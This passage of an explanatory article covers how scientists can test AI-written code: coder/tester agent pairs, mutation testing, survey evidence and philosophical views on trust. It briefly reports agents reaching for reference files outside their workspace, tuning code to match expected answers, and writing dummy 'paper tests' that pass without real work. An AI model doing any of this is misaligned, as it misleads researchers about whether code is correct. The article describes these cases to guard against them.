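Because of these failures, Hamdi and colleagues tried splitting the work between two agents. The coder writes the program, and the tester writes tests from the same task description. The tester receives only a compiled version of the program, which it can run on any input, but it can't read the source. It can't see the coder's conversation either, which makes it harder for the coder's assumptions to slip into the tests.

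The tester keeps its tests and reruns them on each new version. When a version fails, the coder receives written comments and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves. The coder can run its own code only three times before it must hand over a version, and only the tester can approve the final submission.

When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, they had an estimated 88.8% chance of solving a task three times out of three, averaged over the 17 tasks. Astra alone scored 68.8% and Fable alone 79.4% in single responses without running any code. The researchers estimated these figures from five attempts per task. If four of the five are correct, four of the ten possible groups of three contain only correct programs, so the task scores 40%.

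This measure gives higher scores for consistency, and the gain looks smaller in a simple count of correct programs. The pair got 79 out of 85 right, compared with 74 for Fable alone and 70 for Astra alone. With the roles reversed, the score for three out of three was 84.7%, but the pair got only 75 programs right, one more than Fable alone.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from having a separate tester. The pair could run and revise code but the single models could not, and Hamdi and colleagues did not test Fable or Astra as single agents with those abilities. Running code without a separate tester raised Claude Opus 5's three-out-of-three score from 65.9% to 77.1%, though two of the six models that worked as agents did not improve in the same setup. The researchers call the experiment exploratory and recommend comparing both arrangements with the same computing budget. The 85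 runs of the better pair cost about $66.

One run shows how a separate tester can help. Fable wrote a program to calculate how a rubber-like sheet deforms, and Astra tested it. Fable's first version matched an exact solution for uniform deformation to within about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ length units. Many scientists might have accepted the program on that evidence, but Astra tried other loads and meshes, and the program failed seven of Astra's 15 tests.

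After Astra's comments, Fable corrected the calculation of how the internal forces respond to small movements, and the number of failures fell to four. Astra then moved every point on the edge of the sheet by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved with the edge, but one did not. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative in the functions that describe movement within an element. Its third version passed the benchmark and all 27 tests Astra had written by then.

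Moving the whole sheet is a general consistency check, like those that GLM-5.2 relied on too much. It was useful here because Astra used it to look for faults and had many other tests.

A separate tester can still approve wrong code. As testers, Fable approved six wrong programs and Astra approved ten, even though both had an unusually complete description of the task. A scientist's request to an agent is often much shorter, and two agents may well fill its gaps with the same assumption. In the study of planted causal effects by Zhang and colleagues, models from two companies returned the same wrong number.

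### Planting faults to check the tests

A scientist can find out how good a set of tests is by planting faults in the program and seeing whether the tests fail. Software engineers call this mutation testing, and each altered copy of the program is a mutant. According to *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (2018), Timothy Budd built the first tool for it in 1980. Such a tool makes one small change per copy, such as replacing a plus with a minus or deleting a line, and runs the tests on each copy. The score is

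mutation score = faults caught / planted faults that change the program's behaviour

The program in this example can handle the copper bar and also a bar that is half steel. The correct version gives 52.2 degrees at the midpoint after ten minutes, and the exact answer is 52.1. The table shows which planted faults a known-answer test on the copper bar catches at each of two tolerances.

| Planted fault | Midpoint temperature | Tolerance of 2% | Tolerance of 0.5% |
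|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by Δx instead of Δx² | 93.7 | Caught | Caught |
| Reverses the sign of the diffusivity | 190 | Caught | Caught |
| Stops one step early | 52.8 | Missed | Caught |
| Gives steel the conductivity of copper | 52.2 | Missed | Missed |
| Adds a point's two neighbours in the opposite order | 52.2 | No fault to catch | No fault to catch |

The last change has no effect beyond rounding, so it doesn't count. The tests catch two of the remaining four faults with the looser tolerance and three with the tighter one. To catch the missed steel fault, the scientist needs to add a test on the mixed bar, where the joint should settle at 88.9 degrees but would settle at 50 with this fault.

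Experiments on scientific programs have also found that the tolerance matters a lot. In *Using Code Mutation to Study Code Faults in Scientific Software*, Hook (2009) planted faults in eight small numerical routines, ran 1,155 tests, and concluded that a reference answer is of questionable value once its uncertainty exceeds about 80% of the expected output. *Mutation Sensitivity Testing* (Hook and Kelly, 2009) reports that a few well-designed tests can detect many faults, and that tightening the tolerance often helps more than adding tests. *Examining random and designed tests to detect code mistakes in scientific software* (Kelly, Gray and Shao) confirms the effect of tolerance in a series of small programs. It suggests starting with random inputs, then adding tests for boundary conditions in the physics and for the points where the program switches between cases.

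In *Mutant Accuracy Testing for Assessing the Implementation of Numerical Algorithms*, Wu and Mitchell point out that Hook and Kelly treated the original program's output as correct. This makes sense for measuring how sensitive the tests are, but it can't show that the original program is correct.

Tightening a tolerance also makes more correct programs fail, as Li and colleagues note in their work on metamorphic relations. A limit worked out for each calculation can do better than a fixed one. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) tested this on low-precision programs for graphics chips, where rounding errors are large. Its checks, which include an error bound, caught 116 of 124 planted faults that had an effect, while fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. A tool generated the faults by rule, so these figures may not hold for mistakes that people or agents make.

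### When a planted fault changes nothing

No general procedure can identify every planted fault that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. *LittleDarwin* describes the usual practice as avoiding such faults where possible and accepting that some will remain. The makers of MATmute, Hook's tool for planting faults in Matlab programs, say such faults are rare. Wu and Mitchell used the same tool and found that planted faults fairly often left the result of a particular test exactly the same, because the test often did not run the altered code.

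A fault that the tests miss can still do harm. The steel fault leaves the copper bar's temperature unchanged but would ruin a calculation for the mixed bar. A scientist who discarded every such fault would lose the evidence that the tests are incomplete. Someone who can't read the code can ask an agent to search for an input on which the original and altered programs disagree. If the agent finds one, that input can become a new test. If a wide search finds none, the change is probably harmless, though the programs may still disagree on rare inputs.

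Wu and Mitchell hoped to judge a numerical program by how much accuracy it lost when they planted small changes in it, since accurate methods depend on carefully chosen constants. Most changes made the program less accurate, but some improved it, typically by reducing the step size. Some programs with known bugs were also just as sensitive to the changes as the correct ones, so the method could not reliably tell them apart.

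### Mutation testing on AI-written code

Mutation testing was tedious when people planted the faults by hand, but agents can now do it quickly. Barnes has more than 3,100 such tests for vaibify, his tool for supervising agents, and calls them falsification tests. They take over an hour to run, even in parallel. He says they have regularly revealed errors that his other tests missed, including serious ones that were hard to spot.

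Barnes's other tests for vaibify were already extensive. They include more than 16,000 unit tests, which check small parts of the program and together run about 95% of its Python lines. But a test can run a line without detecting a mistake in it. The test code is nearly twice as long as the program, and Barnes says he has never opened a source file.

His experience is encouraging, but it comes from one project without a comparison. Vaibify is also mainly an application for managing files and agents, so many of its tests can check for an exact result. Tests of a simulation with grid error need tolerances, which can let faults pass undetected. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) argues that planted faults are a useful substitute when nobody knows all the real ones. Jing and colleagues relied on the same idea when they planted bugs for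 PBT-Bench.

Mutation testing doesn't protect against an error shared by the program and its test. In the example of the hardening metal, the program returns 425 megapascals and the test expects 425. Almost any planted fault will change the output and make the test fail, so the score may be perfect. If a planted change corrected the agent's misreading, the program would return the right answer, 409, and the test would fail then too. A high score shows that the tests detect changes in the program, but not that the expected answers are right.

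### Who supplies the answers and who may change the tests

The scientist should therefore find out where each expected answer came from. A second agent does not provide an independent check if it copies the answer from the program or from the first agent's explanation. The answer should come from something that existed before the program, such as a published table, a worked textbook example or the scientist's own calculation. If an agent does the calculation, the scientist can check one value by hand, preferably one that depends on a definition or sign that is easy to get wrong.

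Independent tests also have to cover the calculation the scientist plans to run. An exact answer for a perfect cube is independent of the agent, but comparing the code's output with it reveals little about how the code handles distorted elements. The scientist can list the shapes, materials and loads in the research and check which test covers each one. A tester agent can also propose cases the scientist hasn't thought of, as Astra did with the rubber-like sheet.

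The agent that writes the program should not be able to change the tests. The scientist can keep them in a folder the agent cannot edit, or have a separate system run them. Hiding the expected answers from the agent is safer still, because it could otherwise tune the program to match them, as happened with the multiplier of 0.27 in Nguyen's cosmology project. In preliminary runs by Hamdi and colleagues, some agents tried to find the reference programs outside their own workspace, so the researchers isolated the agents from those files.

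Tests sometimes need correcting too, since half the tests Fable wrote without running them were unsound. In the two-agent arrangement, the tester could rewrite or remove its own tests. A scientist might allow this but ask for a reason based on the specification or the source of the expected answer, not just on the program giving a different number. An agent that says a tolerance is too tight should show that the expected numerical error is larger than the tolerance, for example by refining the grid.

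The scientist can also hold back a few tests until the agent says it has finished. If the program fails one and the agent repairs it, the agent has now seen that test, so the repaired version should face a new hidden test and pass all the earlier ones again.

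## Which scientists can use these methods, and for which code?

Few scientists seem to use any of these methods on AI-written code. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, by Gabrielle O'Brien, Reed Milewicz and Nasir Eisty, 506 researchers described a task they had given an AI tool and how they decided whether to accept the result. Of these, 52.8% mentioned running the code, but only 7.5% compared the output with a known result, 2.8% used a test suite, and 1.2% checked the mathematics by hand.

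### How researchers check AI-written code

The true shares are probably higher, because people described one task from memory and may have left things out. In the same group, 28.7% said they regularly used unit tests, about ten times the share who mentioned a test suite. The accounts don't show whether the others forgot to mention their tests or skipped them for AI-written code.

The answers also date from July and August 2025. Almost all came from the United States, mostly from universities. 62% of the researchers named ChatGPT as their main tool, and only seven people named Claude Code. Scientists who now use agents that run their own tests may behave differently.

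Researchers reported much the same checks, and about as many of them, however long they had been programming. Those with less than about four years of programming experience tended to trust the tool more than themselves, while those with more tended to trust themselves more. Researchers were more confident in their checking if they trusted the tool or their own ability to do the task. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty found no reliable link between that confidence and which checks people used, or how many. A colleague's confidence in a piece of AI-written code is therefore a poor guide to how well they tested it.

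The accounts come from a larger survey of 868 scientists, reported in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025). The survey asked about four common practices: version control, testing, code review and continuous integration (running checks automatically after each change). More than a fifth of respondents (191) were unfamiliar with all four. Researchers who accepted more lines of AI-written code at a time tended to feel more productive, though this explained only about a tenth of the variation. The people who feel they gain most from AI may therefore have the most code to test.

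### Which tasks the methods fit

The table shows the five most common tasks in the accounts. The shares come from the survey, but the choice of tests is a judgement.

| Task | Share of accounts | Tests that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Data handling | 23.9% | Small invented table, row counts, shuffled labels |
| Visualization | 19.8% | Known data, with the plotted numbers saved to a file |
| Debugging | 17.4% | The input that failed, plus earlier results that should not change |
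| Mathematical and scientific computing | 11.7% | Exact answers, invariants, manufactured solutions |
| Statistical analysis | 10.9% | Certified data, planted parameters, simulation-based calibration |

Manufactured solutions suit only some of the mathematical computing, and simulation-based calibration (SBC) suits only some of the statistical analysis. Manufactured solutions would work for one researcher's simulation of an electrical discharge in a plasma, but not for another's program that implements formal logic. SBC requires a Bayesian model, but most of the statistical tasks described were things like regressions, significance tests and clustering. The share of each kind of work also varies by field. Mathematical computing made up 21% of engineers' accounts, compared with 14% in the life sciences, while statistical analysis made up 14% in the life sciences and about 5% in engineering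 and the physical sciences.

Most researchers checked plots by looking at them, and one said they would probably accept a plot immediately. That is reasonable if the AI has only changed the colours or labels, but a plot can look fine even if the program dropped half the data before drawing it. The scientist can have the program save the numbers it plots and then check them like any other table.

When an AI debugs code, it can remove the error message but leave the results wrong. In 31 of the 88 debugging accounts, the only check researchers reported was running the code. Suppose a script stops because one of four readings is "n/a", and the AI gets it to run by treating "n/a" as zero. If the other readings are 10, 20 and 30, the mean should be 20, but the repaired script returns 15. A better check than running the script is to work out the right answer for the input that failed, and to confirm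 that inputs which worked before still give the same results.

Researchers also used AI to translate programs into another language (4.7% of accounts) or make them faster (4.2%). In these cases they can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, though the old version may be wrong too.

### Testing a data-handling script

Cleaning, merging and reshaping data is the most common AI-assisted task in the survey, and scripts that do it are among the easiest to test. Suppose a script merges a table of measurements with a table of where each sample came from, then calculates the average measurement. The scientist makes up four samples with values of 10, 20, 30 and 40, whose mean is 25. She lists the last sample twice in the second table, as can happen by mistake in real records. If the script doesn't handle the duplicate, the merged table contains the last sample twice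 and the mean becomes 28. With thousands of real samples, the same fault might change the mean too little for anyone to notice.

The scientist should also count the rows. Four measurements should give four rows after the merge, so a count of five exposes the fault. Counting also catches a script that duplicates every row, even though the mean stays at 25. But it misses a script that loses the first row and duplicates the last, which leaves four rows but raises the mean to 32.5. Row counts also work on the real data, for which nobody knows the right mean.

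If the script calculates a total, the values 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are more informative. The total should be 1,111, and each digit shows how many times the script counted the corresponding row. A total of 2,111 means it counted the last row twice, and 1,011 means it left out the third.

The invented table should include the awkward features of the real data, such as repeated names, stray spaces or codes for missing values. Many datasets mark a missing value with a number such as 99. If the four values are 10, 20, 30 and 99, the mean of the known values is 20, but a script that treats 99 as a measurement returns 39.75.

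Some researchers in the survey already do this. One created two small data files whose answers were easy to work out, and another used a small dataset with a known regression result. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty suggest that AI tools should offer such datasets by default. This would save time, but the scientist should still work out the expected answer. In *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*, Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025) warn about "paper tests", in which an agent uses made-up inputs or dummy functions that pass the test without doing the real work. The scientist can guard against this by saving the invented table in the same format as the real data and running the whole script on it.

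When an analysis runs in several steps, its results can also go out of date. In Barnes's example, step 8 uses a file that step 2 created. If an agent later changes step 2 without telling the researcher, step 8's result will be out of date, even if both steps passed their tests. The simplest protection is to rerun everything from the raw data before publishing.

### Shuffled labels and data with no effect

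Many data scripts end by comparing groups, such as treated and untreated patients. A scientist can test such a script by randomly shuffling the group labels in the input file, rerunning the script, and repeating this many times. The shuffled labels no longer mean anything, so a significance test at the usual 5% level should find a difference in about 5% of the runs.

Suppose the script duplicates every patient during a merge. The group averages are still right, but the significance test counts each patient twice. In a large study, it would then report a significant difference in about 17% of shuffles, or about 33 false alarms in 200 shuffles instead of 10. The scientist has to shuffle the labels before the merge to detect this. If they shuffle afterwards, the two copies of a patient can end up in different groups, and the rate falls back to about 5%, which hides the fault.

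Shuffling can also raise false alarms about a correct script. If a trial assigned whole schools to a new teaching method, the scientist has to shuffle the labels of whole schools, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another. Daily measurements cause a similar problem because each day often resembles the last. In such cases it may be easier to simulate data with the same structure and no effect.

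A script that never finds a difference raises no false alarms in either test. For example, the merge might erase a real effect by matching patients with other people's outcomes. The scientist should also add a known amount, say 5 units, to every treated patient's outcome in the input file. The estimated difference between the group averages should then rise by 5, but it will hardly change if the merge has scrambled the patients.

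### Why the expected answer should come first

People may be more likely to look for a mistake when they dislike the result. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this on 1,036 applicants for research positions at the World Bank, who had to analyse data as part of their application.

The applicants first saw results from six trials of teaching matched to pupils' level, all of which had found gains of between 0.08 and 0.16 standard deviations. They then guessed the effect in an invented trial of the same kind, covering 480 schools in two states, and analysed the data one state at a time. An accompanying document explained that 99 meant a missing test score. Applicants who left the 99s in would find a gain of about 0.15 in one state and a loss of about 0.16 in the other, while those who removed them would find almost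 no effect in either. Ferman and Finamor randomly chose whether each applicant would come across the gain or the loss first.

Of the applicants who could run a regression and were due to see the gain first, 7.8% noticed the problem in the first state. Ferman and Finamor estimate that an unexpected result raised the chance of noticing it by 1.4 percentage points, or almost 20%.

The evidence for this difference is fairly weak. The planned comparison used only the first state and gave a difference of 1.0 point, which was far from statistically significant. The estimate of 1.4 points (p = 0.051) comes from an analysis that Ferman and Finamor added later, which also includes applicants who noticed the problem only in the second state. The applicants were also analysing data for a job application, which differs somewhat from checking an AI's code for their own research.

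The low detection rate matters at least as much. About nine in ten applicants missed the mistake, even when the first result contradicted what they had seen in earlier trials. Most had recorded a guess between 0.08 and 0.16 before they began, so writing down a guess about a research result seems to offer little protection. When a result differs from a guess, the guess may be wrong and the result may be a real discovery. But the mean of 10, 20, 30 and 40 has to be 25, so a result of 28 is much harder to explain away.

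If the scientist sees 28 before working out the answer, they may find a reason to accept it. Bridgeford and colleagues therefore recommend describing the tests, with their inputs and expected outputs, before asking an AI for the code. This also forces the scientist to decide what the program should do in awkward cases.

Ferman and Finamor suspect that the same bias affects tests in which researchers hope to find nothing, although their experiment did not examine this. A scientist who shuffles the labels and finds no effect may be satisfied and stop there, even if the script cannot detect one. This is another reason to also add a known effect.

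### Knowledge, effort and computing time

The table compares the methods. Its entries are rough judgements, not measurements, and they assume that an AI writes most of the test code.

| Method | What the scientist has to know | Time to set up | Computing cost | Where it is most useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small invented table | What should happen to each row | Minutes | Seconds | Data handling in any field |
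| Shuffled labels or data with no effect | Which labels can be swapped | About an hour | Hundreds of runs | Medicine, biology, social science |
| Exact or published answer | Where to find one, and how close is close enough | An hour to a day | One run per answer | Physics, engineering, standard statistics |
| Comparison with an older program | How to run the older program | A few hours | Two runs per input | Translated or faster versions |
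| Invariants and metamorphic relations | What must stay the same, and what must change | About an hour | From one run to hundreds | Simulations, chemistry, optimisation |
| Parameter recovery | How the data arise | A few hours | 100 to 1,000 fits | Psychology, pharmacology, astronomy |
| Manufactured solutions | The equation, some calculus, and the expected order of accuracy | Days the first time | Runs on three or more grids | Heat, fluid flow, ice sheets |
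| SBC | The prior, how to simulate data, and how to read plots of ranks | Days the first time | Hundreds or thousands of fits | Bayesian models in any field |

Most of these methods depend more on knowledge of the subject than on programming. A biologist who can't write Python still knows how many samples went into a merge. Bridgeford and colleagues, however, think scientists should be fluent in at least one programming language before relying on AI for code, and should read and understand what it writes. Their rules come from experience rather than an experiment, but the advice makes sense for software that many people will use. For a short script that merges two tables, testing it on a small invented table probably protects a non-programmer better than trying to read the code.

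Tests with manufactured solutions take little computing time in one dimension but can take a lot in three. With the scheme used for the copper bar, halving the grid spacing in three dimensions requires eight times as many points and four times as many time steps, so each run takes 32 times as long as the one before. If the coarsest grid takes one minute, the third takes about 17 hours. The tester can shorten the runs by starting with a very coarse grid, provided that the error already shrinks at a steady rate on grids that coarse.

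If each SBC fit takes two minutes, 1,000 fits take 33 hours on one processor core. The fits don't depend on one another, so a computer with 16 cores can finish in about two hours if each fit uses a single core. But many Bayesian programs run four chains of draws in parallel. If each two-minute fit already uses four cores, the same computer needs more than eight hours.

These computing times are manageable for many models. Talts and colleagues used 10,000 simulated datasets in most of their examples and 1,000 in the most complicated, and none took longer than a few hours on computing clusters. But if each fit takes two hours instead of two minutes, the test takes at least five days on the 16-core computer. *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021), a comparison of methods for fitting simulators to data, left SBC out because hundreds of fits would have required too much computation for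 most of the methods.

A scientist with a slow model can start with ten or twenty simulated datasets. Talts and colleagues say even a few are useful for finding gross errors. Gelman and colleagues describe a single planted value and full simulation-based calibration as two ends of a spectrum, so the scientist can choose a number of datasets in between. Säilynoja and colleagues advise weighing the computing budget against the power of the check. There seems to be no firm rule for how many fits are enough. *Comparing MCMC algorithms in Stochastic Volatility Models using Simulation Based Calibration* (2024), which tests models of financial markets, uses an arbitrary number.

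The results also take time to interpret because each parameter has its own plot. Inspecting every plot is unrealistic when a model has many parameters, according to the study of market models. A scientist could closely inspect the few quantities that will appear in the paper and have a script flag any others that fall outside their bands.

Modrák and colleagues point out that a failed simulation-based calibration (SBC) test is easier to interpret if the scientist already trusts two of the three parts involved: the simulator, the model code and the method that computes the posterior. If an agent writes a model in Stan and the scientist has personally checked a short simulator, the scientist has good reason to look at the model code first. If the agent has also written its own sampler, the error could be there too. Using established software where possible therefore makes SBC more practical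 for people who can't read the code.

### What an AI can set up and what the scientist must decide

An AI can do most of the setup for these tests. It can write the loop that runs 1,000 fits, spread them over several cores, shuffle labels, derive source terms and draw the plots. Bridgeford and colleagues consider AI exceptionally good at finding unusual cases that a person might miss, such as empty files or extreme values. A scientist can ask the AI for a list of such cases before writing the invented table.

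It's less clear how well an AI chooses what to test. Hamdi and colleagues gave every model the name and description of each test it had to write, so the scores reflect how well the models turn a chosen test into code more than how well they choose one. A scientist can likewise describe each test in a sentence or two and have the AI write the code.

An agent may also write a test and then judge informally whether its program has passed. Barnes recommends letting an ordinary script decide whether the program has passed, because a script applies the same rule every time. The agent can write the script, while the scientist supplies the expected answer and the tolerance and keeps both where the agent can't change them.

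The scientist's tests can also help choose between several AI-written programs. Hamdi and colleagues estimate that Claude Opus 5, working as an agent that could run its code, had a 96.5% chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of solving it all three times. So in about a fifth of cases, the three attempts would include both right and wrong programs. The scientist needs a test to tell them apart, because only one of the three may be right.

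Some decisions depend on facts that are not in the data or the code. In the merge example, the right mean was 25 because somebody had entered the last sample twice by mistake. If that sample had come from two sites, the scientist might want to keep both rows, and 28 could be the right answer. An AI can point out the repeat and offer to remove it, but only someone who knows how the laboratory collected the samples can say which answer to expect.

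## How far do passed tests justify trust in code nobody has read?

Even a good set of tests covers only a tiny share of what a large program could do. Some philosophers of science think this makes the reliability of large programs unknowable in general. Others think scientists can trust a program without following its steps if a reliable process produced the result.

### Counting the paths

Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, base the pessimistic view on branches, the points where a condition determines what a program does next. Each yes/no branch can double the number of paths a run can take through the program. They assume about one branch per ten lines, so a 500-line program has 50 branches and, if these are independent, 2⁵⁰ or about 10¹⁵ paths. Testing all of them at a million a second would take about 36 years. Another 100 lines would raise that to about 37,000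 years, so faster computers don't help much.

Elsewhere in science, researchers estimate errors from a sample. A hundred or so readings may be enough to show how far off a thermometer usually is. Symons and Horner argue that this doesn't work in general for software, because a program with branches need not have errors that behave like random variables, as statistical methods require. They conclude that the only general way to learn how errors are distributed in a program is to test every path, which they consider impractical beyond about 10⁸ paths.

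This step seems too strong, because a tester can sample inputs instead of paths. If the program gets the right answer on 300 inputs drawn at random from those the research will use, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 1% of such inputs. This holds however many paths the program has, just as the precision of an opinion poll hardly depends on the size of the country. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, consider a similar proposal to run a program for a long time and analyse its errors. They object that the statistics describe the behaviour observed and not the program itself. But a scientist who needs correct outputs for a known range of inputs mostly cares about behaviour.

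In practice, it is difficult to supply a reference answer for each of the 300 inputs. Code with a failure rate below 1% can also contain a rare fault, like the endless loop that very long messages triggered in Apple's hash functions.

### Do all the paths need testing?

Symons and Horner accept, up to a point, the reply that most of the paths don't matter. Nobody needs to test how a car's airbag software behaves above 300 miles per hour, though they add that we then know nothing about what it does at those speeds. But an untested path in a pacemaker's software might harm the patient, so its designers normally keep the number of paths very low.

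For a scientist, the reply works only if the research run stays within what the tests covered, and a coverage tool can help check that. Branches are also rarely independent. If the pipe-flow program checks in two places whether the flow is turbulent, two of the four combinations can never happen.

Another reply is that one well-designed test can reveal faults that affect many paths. Each run follows only one path, but a fault on one side of a branch affects half of all paths, so a test on any of them may reveal it. With 50 independent branches, two runs can cover both sides of every branch, and nine well-chosen runs can cover all four combinations of outcomes for every pair of branches. A solver also repeats its formulas at each grid point and time step, so a manufactured solution that varies across the grid can test many combinations in one run.

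This reply is weaker for faults that depend on many branches. If a fault appears only when five branches all go a particular way, a random run has one chance in 32 of reaching it, and 100 random runs will miss it about 4% of the time. If it requires 20 branches to do so, the chance is about one in a million per run.

Even testing every path would not prove a program correct. The one-pass variance program follows the same path for any four numbers, yet its results were right for small numbers and wrong for very large ones.

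Some checks are still possible when there are too many cases to run. Model checking uses logic to prove that a system has a stated property without running each case. Symons and Horner report that it has verified circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states. In a reply to critics, they accept that such methods work within their domains, but they point out that the proof concerns a model of the software, not the software itself.

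Angius, one of those critics, argues in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science* that science without software faces a similar limit. Nobody can check a law of nature in every case, so scientists have always had to generalise from the cases they tested. This seems right, but a physical law usually applies smoothly across neighbouring cases, while a program can behave quite differently on either side of a branch. Symons and Horner's later paper also offers a formal proof that no method can verify every program that does arithmetic, though they acknowledge that probably nobody working on software verification was hoping for such a method.

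### Proof and convincing evidence

Roache makes a much stronger claim for manufactured solutions. He compares code verification to proving a theorem, because a program either is or is not second-order accurate, and the work ends once the tester has shown that it is. He considers it nearly pointless to verify a program on simpler problems after a thorough test on a complicated solution. However, he calls the result a "convincing demonstration", not a mathematical proof.

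A tester measures the program's error on three or four grids and infers that it would keep shrinking on finer ones. This inference generalises from a few cases, but it is strong because a wrong coefficient or a missing term would almost certainly change how the error shrinks. It depends on the program using the same formulas on every grid and not having been written to pass this particular test. Both conditions can be checked by reading the code, and a tester who hasn't read it can try an unexpected grid size and a manufactured solution that the agent has never seen.

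Roache worries that people apply the wrong standard of proof. He says opponents of a nuclear waste site have argued that the project should be canceled because a program can't be proved correct. He points out that some philosophers think Newton's laws can't be proved either, and nobody would cancel a project for relying on them.

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz (1994) made the best-known case against claims of proof, in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They argue that nobody can verify a model of an open natural system, such as groundwater, if "verify" means establishing that the model is true. Nobody can measure all the rock the water flows through, outside influences may change, and several models may fit the same measurements. Even a good fit may come from two errors that cancel. Observations can therefore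 support a model only partially.

Almost all of this argument is about the world, not the code. Oreskes and her colleagues accept that the mathematical parts of a model, such as an algorithm in its program, may be verifiable because they form a closed system. So it may be possible to verify that the copper bar program solves the heat equation, but not that a real bar follows that equation. The point about cancelling errors also applies to code, as when a doubled diffusivity made up for the missing heat loss.

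Symons and Horner describe the 1994 paper as urging policy makers not to rely on such models. The paper does say the models are useful, mainly for exploring questions and challenging existing ideas, but it also says their predictions are always open to doubt.

### Trusting a reliable process

If proof is unavailable, scientists need some other reason to believe a program's output. *Grounds for trust*, by the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, proposes one called computational reliabilism. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it produces trustworthy results most of the time. The researcher doesn't have to follow the steps. No human could follow the billions of steps in a large simulation, even after reading every line of the code.

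Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, agreement between models built on different assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic, but they offer no way to measure how much each source contributes.

The view suits unread code because it treats testing as a basis for trust in its own right. One problem is that Durán and Formanek require reasons to believe that the tests are reliable, and those reasons may need support in turn. They admit that they can't say where this chain ends. With AI-written code, the same agent can write the program, the source term that tests it and the script that checks the result. A scientist can end the chain in practice with something simple enough to check directly, such as the value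 of a source term at one point or the mean of four invented numbers.

Julian Newman objects that programs become impossible to understand because of poor engineering, and that a well-designed program has separate parts that people can check. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides details so that a programmer can use a part without knowing how it works. Both points seem fair. A scientist who asks an agent for separate parts can test each one, which makes faults easier to find, but the tests are still necessary.

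A technically reliable process can also fail to justify the conclusion that researchers draw from it. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, describes a 2016 neural network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. When its makers retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently learned some real difference between the two groups of photographs. Durán argues that this gives no reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that the network had no information about. He therefore holds that the evidence for a reliable algorithm must also include scientific theory and the judgment of research communities.

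### When every program is new

Durán and Formanek borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today and "remains at one's disposal", it will probably make a good cup tomorrow. The same reasoning applies to an established program like CLASS, because thousands of runs by many researchers provide evidence about the next run. When an agent writes a new program for each project, good results from one program don't provide the same evidence about the next.

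The agent's own track record supports only a general expectation about its programs. In the study by Hamdi and colleagues, the same model often wrote both correct and incorrect programs for the same task. The record also has to come from the right kind of work. An agent may be very reliable at writing Python, less reliable at finite element programs, and poor at plate bending, and a new program can belong to all three categories. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right category the generality problem, and it affects every theory that bases trust on the reliability of a process. If a company replaces the model, the old record describes a system the scientist no longer uses.

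Durán argues that reliability depends on how an algorithm would perform over a suitable range of cases, not only on its past results. A new program can therefore be reliable before it has any history, and tests are a way to find out whether it is. He also warns that an algorithm may be reliable only in some settings. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, sold well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

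A laboratory can run the same set of tests on every program that an agent writes for a type of problem. The tests then build up a history that carries over when the AI model is replaced. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) takes a related approach by applying computational reliabilism to teams of people and AI systems, counting a team's ability to outperform its members as one sign of reliability. Any such history depends on records, which are often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* found that 83% of 24 automated research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

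Years of use don't by themselves justify trust in a program. Roache reports that several specialists think users generally shouldn't assume that commercial, open-source or government programs have gone through code verification. Symons and Horner cite a 1997 study by Les Hatton of about 15 scientific programs, each at least 50,000 lines long, whose results were accurate to one significant digit at most. Code that people wrote and have used for years is therefore a low standard for judging AI-written code.

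### Severe tests

The number of tests a program has passed is a poor measure of how much to trust it. A better criterion comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that the claim would probably have failed if it were false. For code, a test is severe against a given fault if a program with that fault would probably fail it. The table compares tests on four faults from earlier examples. Where a test's result depends on chance, the pass mark is set so that a correct program fails no more than about 5% of the time.

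| Fault | Weaker test | Chance of passing | More severe test | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing exponent | Total heat stays constant | 100% | Exact answer, within 0.5% | 0% |
| Heat loss with the wrong sign | Manufactured solution, source term from the agent's equation | 100% | Manufactured solution, source term from the scientist's equation | 0% |
| 95% intervals that are right only 91.4% of the time | Coverage over 100 datasets | 64% | Coverage over 1,000 datasets | 0.3% |
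| Program ignores the data | Simulation-based calibration, ranks of the parameter | About 95% | Simulation-based calibration, ranks of the log-likelihood (1,000 datasets) | Almost 0% |

More data helps catch only the fault in the third row. A program with either of the first two faults would still pass the weaker test, even if the test were repeated a thousand times.

A test's severity also depends on the fault in question. For example, checking the program against the exact answer for the copper bar does not test the code for steel. No method is therefore the most severe overall, so a scientist has to ask which faults the program might plausibly have and whether some test would expose each one.

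By planting faults, a tester can estimate the severity of the tests against many faults at once. Suppose the tests catch 60 out of 60. If they missed a share m of such faults, the chance of catching all 60 would be (1 − m)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when m is 4.9%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the tests miss no more than about 5% of such faults. A single miss among the 60 would raise this limit to 7.7%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300 faults without a miss. Salari and Knupp's result of ten out of ten gives a limit of only 26%.

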